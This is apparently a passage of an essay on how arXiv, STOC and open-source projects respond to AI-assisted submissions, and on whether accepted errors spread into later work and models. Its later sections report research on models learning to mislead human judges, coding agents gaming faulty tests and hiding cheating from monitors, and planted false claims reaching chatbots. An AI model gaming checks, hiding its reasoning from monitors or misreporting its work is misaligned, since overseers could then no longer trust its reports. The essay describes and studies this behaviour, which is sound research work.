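arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, setting another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to tell whether the cap slowed submissions, especially as they vary with the seasons and conference deadlines.

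With a cap of two papers each, at least 21,076 different people must have submitted something in October, unless arXiv made exceptions. The cap limits how many papers each person can submit, but not how many people submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits and not to every author, so members of large collaborations can take turns. If the aim is to share moderators' time more fairly, total submissions may be the wrong measure, and waiting times for authors who send one or two papers would be more informative.

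An example from Liu and colleagues allows a rough comparison of submission limits with fees. Two quick acceptance-oriented papers earn 0.70 even under careful review, while one exploratory paper that takes as long as both earns 0.45. A limit of one paper per author makes the exploratory paper the better choice, since one acceptance-oriented paper earns only 0.35. A submission fee would have the same effect only if it exceeded 0.25, the level at which the two options earn the same (0.70 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.45 − 0.25). Such a fee would take more than half of the exploratory author's earnings, whereas the limit would take nothing.

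Neither a submission limit nor a fee works if every reviewer relies on proxies. A single acceptance-oriented paper then earns 0.55 and an exploratory one 0.25, so an author limited to one paper will write the acceptance-oriented one. Charging the same fee for both leaves the gap between them unchanged. The example assumes that people who write more papers write less valuable ones, which many prolific researchers would dispute.

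### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted different rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the rules address its 99-member programme committee's concern that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. The committee expected more submissions, more mediocre ones, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions.

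Each author could submit at most five papers, so that the committee could still discuss them properly. Authors could use LLMs if they disclosed substantive use. Submissions were public and carried the authors' names, because the committee wanted authors to stand behind their work and to send finished papers instead of drafts rushed out for the deadline. Reviewers could also put public papers into an LLM without breaching confidentiality.

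Publishing authors' names may make them more careful, because anyone who finds a mistake can see whose it is. It is unlikely to help reviewers find more errors, since hiding authors' identities made no significant difference to how many they found in Godlee's experiment at the *BMJ*. Names also let reviewers rely on reputation, which Kusumegi and colleagues feared would replace good writing as a sign of quality.

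The most unusual requirement is STOC's 20- to 30-minute video, in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the result, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. The *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI for slides and editing but not to give the talk. Authors can't use the video to fix an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

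Requiring a video explanation restores some of the effort that AI removed from writing. Explaining a proof for half an hour is fairly easy for someone who understands it and hard for someone who doesn't, so the video can be a costly signal in Spence's sense. But it doesn't check the proof, because an author may explain an argument very well despite having overlooked a gap, or explain a correct AI-written proof badly. An author could also rehearse an AI-written script, since nobody asks questions during a recording. A short live interview would be harder to fake, but also much harder to organise.

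The STOC committee forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and possibly many more without new rules. The public list had 1,665, before any withdrawals for failing to upload a video by 16 November. If one committee member watched each video, at 25 minutes apiece, the committee would need about 694 hours, or about seven hours per member.

Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite the rules. Submissions to SODA and ITCS, two other theory conferences, had grown by 50% and 66%, but their deadlines came earlier, and AI improved a great deal before STOC's. We can't tell whether the limit helped because we don't know how many papers STOC would have received under its old rules. The limit may have held some people back, since at least one author is on five of the listed papers. It would be interesting to know how many papers had authors who failed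 to send a video, how good those papers were, and whether poor talks were linked to errors in proofs.

### Vouching for newcomers

Some open-source projects judge contributors before they look at the code. In a vouching system, a project accepts pull requests only from people whom an established member has vouched for. arXiv's endorsement rule works similarly. Afroz and colleagues describe projects that have gone further, accepting contributions by invitation only or rejecting all unsolicited pull requests.

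Vouching can make people more careful if the established member risks their own standing, but it can be a formality if members vouch for anyone who asks politely. People can also fake a good track record. One contributor quoted by Afroz and colleagues warned that some people build realistic GitHub profiles so that they can later slip malicious code into software that others depend on. Maintainers who trust such a person may then check their code less carefully.

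It's also doubtful that vouching would save much reviewing. In the projects that Afroz and colleagues studied, turning away every one-time contributor would have cut the number of pull requests by less than 6%. It could have saved a larger share of maintainers' time if those contributors' pull requests took longer to review. No studies seem to compare faulty code in projects before and after they introduced vouching.

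The table compares the rules by how they might work. Apart from the submission totals, most of the entries are reasoning and not measurements.

| Rule | Fewer submissions | Higher chance of being caught | Larger loss when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No | Only if authors disclose and reviewers then look harder | Only if the venue punishes silence |
| Rejecting text that looks AI-written | Yes, including sound work | For AI use, but not for errors | The paper |
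| One-year ban | Perhaps, from careless authors | No, unless arXiv also searches harder | A year's access, sometimes more |
| Monthly cap | From the most prolific submitters, though the total still rose | Only if moderators use the time saved | A slot, for people near the limit |
| Public names and papers | Unknown | More people can look | Reputation |
| Explanatory video | Unknown | For lack of understanding, but not for errors | The paper |
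| Vouching | From strangers | Only if the established member examines the work | The standing of both people |

Curl used another lever when it ended its bug bounty, which was to remove the reward for sending something in.

### Who bears the cost

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap ties the amount of science entering the record to volunteers' time instead of to how much science people are doing. Someone with AI tools and an automated lab may now get from a question to a result in days, and a third good paper in a month has to wait just as a bad one does. The objection is fair because the cap ignores quality, but moderators' time was already limited, and prolific authors were taking it from everyone else. arXiv could reduce the harm by raising the limit for people whose earlier papers have held up, though it would then have to judge which papers those are.

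Researchers with many co-authors can get around the cap most easily because they can take turns submitting, which a researcher working alone can't do. Endorsement is also easiest to get for people in large departments, who can ask a colleague, and hardest for those outside universities who know nobody in the field. Until January an academic email address was enough, which already excluded some of the same people. STOC lets authors request exceptions to its rules by email, so someone who can't easily record a talk can at least ask for one.

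In open source, restrictions on newcomers may also harm the projects that impose them. Maintainers usually start as users, send a small fix, and take on more work over the years. A project that turns newcomers away may therefore run short of maintainers later. Afroz and colleagues found that projects tend to choose defensive measures because these take little effort and protect reviewing time immediately. One community said it had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years.

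Mentoring can suffer even where newcomers can still contribute. In the mailing-list archive that Afroz and colleagues analysed, open-source mentors recalled that beginners' mistakes used to show what they had misunderstood, so mentors could help. LLMs now hide those misunderstandings, and one mentor felt that reviewing had become unpaid work for robots.

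## Do accepted errors shape what people and models produce next?

After a venue accepts an error, other authors may cite it, AI developers may train models on it, and submitters who see that it got through may try the same thing. Experiments support parts of this account well, but nobody seems to have measured how much errors accepted by journals, courts and software projects have changed commercial AI models.

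### The same phantom in many papers

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, saw a manuscript that cited a 2021 article he never wrote, "Education governance and datafication". He does work on those subjects and has published in the journal that the reference named. Williamson (2026) explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that a web search then turned up the same title in a different journal, credited to him and a real co-author. That article doesn't exist either. Tay (2025) reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar showed 43 citations of the nonexistent article.

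Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. According to Information Matters, a non-existent article can therefore appear in a search once several papers cite it, and many researchers assume that anything listed there exists. Zhao and colleagues' audit counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so its estimates probably leave out such articles.

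Repeated citation doesn't prove that authors copy from each other, because they may all have used the same faulty source. Years before ChatGPT, Elsevier's author guidelines included a made-up reference to illustrate formatting. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found that it had nearly 400 citations. By 2019 it had more than 500, according to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), which attributes the citations to sloppy writing, sloppy quality control and possibly a software bug. Xu and colleagues found that their most repeated faulty reference, which appeared in 16 papers, gives the wrong title for a real paper. They noticed that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that many conferences use for reviewing, returns the same wrong title.

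Xu and colleagues traced one clear case of papers copying an error from an earlier paper, but repetition was uncommon in their sample. Nine titles accounted for 46 of the 739 invalid references they confirmed, and no other title appeared in more than two papers.

The phantom Williamson reference probably has several origins. In *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative artificial intelligence models?*, which Badalova and Mayr cite, Spennemann traced it through 137 papers and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. If authors had mostly copied it from one another, more of the references should match. The variety suggests that models often create new versions by combining the same authors, keywords and journals. Yet Tay points out that some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, so the first version may have been a human mistake, unless those dates are wrong.

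### From the record into a model

Once a phantom appears in enough papers, a model may learn it as if it were real. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) cites evidence that a model is more likely to reproduce text that appears often in its training data. A model could therefore recall a phantom with 43 citations more easily than a genuine article with one. This is an inference, since the evidence concerns training text in general.

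Spennemann also had AI write ten essays on datafication and school governance. In these essays, 9.2% of the references were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom reference. The model might have learned it from published papers, but it could also have found it on the web or generated the same likely combination again.

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is better evidence that errors can pass from papers into models. According to Gizmodo, it may come from software that read straight across two columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to AI training data, and it has since turned up in AI answers and peer-reviewed journals. Lenient review didn't cause the original error, but reviewers let later papers repeat it. The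 phrase is also hard to remove from training data, because a filter that deleted every document containing it would delete the articles that expose the error.

In a Swedish experiment on planted falsehoods, Osmanovic Thunström's team published two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024 about "bixonimania", a disease they had made up. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the name given for the preprints' lead author translates to "lying loser". Within months, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity were presenting the disease as real, according to the newsletter aicentral. A peer-reviewed paper in *Cureus* then cited one of the preprints as evidence, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2026.

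So a false claim can reach both commercial chatbots and a journal. But a chatbot with a search tool can repeat a web page it never trained on, and the preprint server hadn't reviewed the papers. The experiment shows that a false claim can spread just by being online, but not whether acceptance by a journal would have made it spread further.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether models learn accepted errors from training data, because OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of that data, according to an extract on Information for Practice. Researchers could instead invent a few hundred plausible references, put a random half of them in public documents, and later question new models with web search turned off. If the models produced the public half more often, training would be the likely reason, but the experiment would itself add false references to public documents.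 Nobody seems to have done comparable tracing, even of single errors, for court filings or merged code.

### What a model learns from approval

Training text is only one influence on a model. After pretraining, developers usually tune it on some form of approval. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works like this:

1. People rate or compare answers.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements.
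3. The first model answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

For code and mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with automatic tests.

Suppose a judge approves every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. A model that is right with probability p then wins approval at the rate

p + (1 − p)f.

If a model is right 50% of the time, and the judge approves every right answer and 40% of wrong ones, the judge approves 70% of answers overall. If the model's wrong answers become more convincing and the judge approves 65% of them, overall approval rises to 82.5%, though the model is right no more often. Reaching 82.5% through accuracy alone would require the model to be right about 71% of the time. Both changes earn the same reward, so training favours whichever is easier to make.

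Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They used two reward models for the question answering, both based on human judgements. The reward for programs depended on passing only the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests of their own.

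The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge a model's answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table covers only the problems that both versions got wrong.

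| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Each question had two possible answers, and after the model was trained, the readers approved more of its wrong answers than they would have by tossing a coin. The model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and give more consistent arguments for a wrong choice. Its programs had become harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote.

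When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This is good evidence that the weak reward caused the problem. But the models had only seven billion parameters and are now very old, and someone with an afternoon to check an answer would surely do better than someone with three minutes. We shouldn't assume the effect is the same size in current models.

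The tests that reward guessing, which Kalai and colleagues criticize, are a similar case. Of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at, nine give no credit for "I don't know". They would change the scoring so that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a level of confidence stated in the question. A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t),

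which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering and should abstain. Under the usual scoring it would expect to gain 0.6. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 75% as two points, but its own formula gives three.)

This argument proves that guessing raises a model's score under the usual scoring, but it doesn't show how many of a real model's errors come from guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees with the argument and adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, but it runs no new tests of either claim.

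Later work shows that making the judge stricter can also backfire. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized coding agents when a monitor detected signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. In a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, penalizing only a model's final actions also led to concealment, which carried over to new tasks.

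These results concern approval that developers use as a training reward. A journal's decision to accept a paper normally isn't used that way, but it could be if developers trained research agents to get good scores from AI reviewers. The flaws that those reviewers miss would then matter a great deal.

### Copying a cheat that somebody accepted

A model can also respond to an accepted error that it sees while working, without further training. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents were instructed not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could still cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test required.

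When agents running one OpenAI model worked in teams, each could open a file showing what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work and 7% of agents working alone. Other OpenAI models and two open models responded in the same direction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

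Some agents cheated without seeing an example. Vaid told 68 agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Among 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such message, 4 cheated. This fits the earlier argument about incentives, since telling agents about the weak check was enough to change what many of them submitted.

Rejecting cheats reduced later cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Agents then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 (34%) still cheated. Vaid calls this "little protection" in the abstract and "partial protection" in the discussion. The second description seems fairer, because 34% is far below 94% but still about five times the rate among agents working alone.

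A stricter acceptance standard alone therefore may not stop a bad method from spreading, likely because the next agent can still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would work better. Journals similarly usually keep rejected manuscripts confidential, whereas anyone can read a closed pull request on a public project. It is unclear whether that difference matters for people.

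When a teammate warned the others about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the system hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already accepted it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. If people behave at all similarly, retracting published work would undo only part of its effect.

The habit didn't last long, however. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over using only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. None of the models' weights changed, so Vaid leaves open whether training on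 accepted cheats would have lasting effects.

### Do people do the same?

Vaid cites experiments from 1990 and 2008 in which people broke rules more often after seeing evidence that others had. The 1990 work, on littering in public places, makes it plausible that submitters imitate each other, but dropping a leaflet has much milder consequences for a person than putting their name to an invented reference.

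Evidence about researchers is indirect. Zhao and colleagues compared senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated references with similar authors whose papers didn't. On arXiv, the first group had published 62% fewer papers before 2023, but by 2025 the gap had closed. This could have happened because careless work was rewarded and people did more of it, or because inexperienced researchers gained the most from LLMs, whether or not anyone copied anyone else.

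A better study would follow researchers whose colleague published a paper with invented references, and similar researchers whose colleague had such a paper rejected. If the first group's later papers had more invented references, acceptance would be a likely cause. Conferences that check every reference, as ICLR and ACL did in 2026, already have some of the records this study would need.
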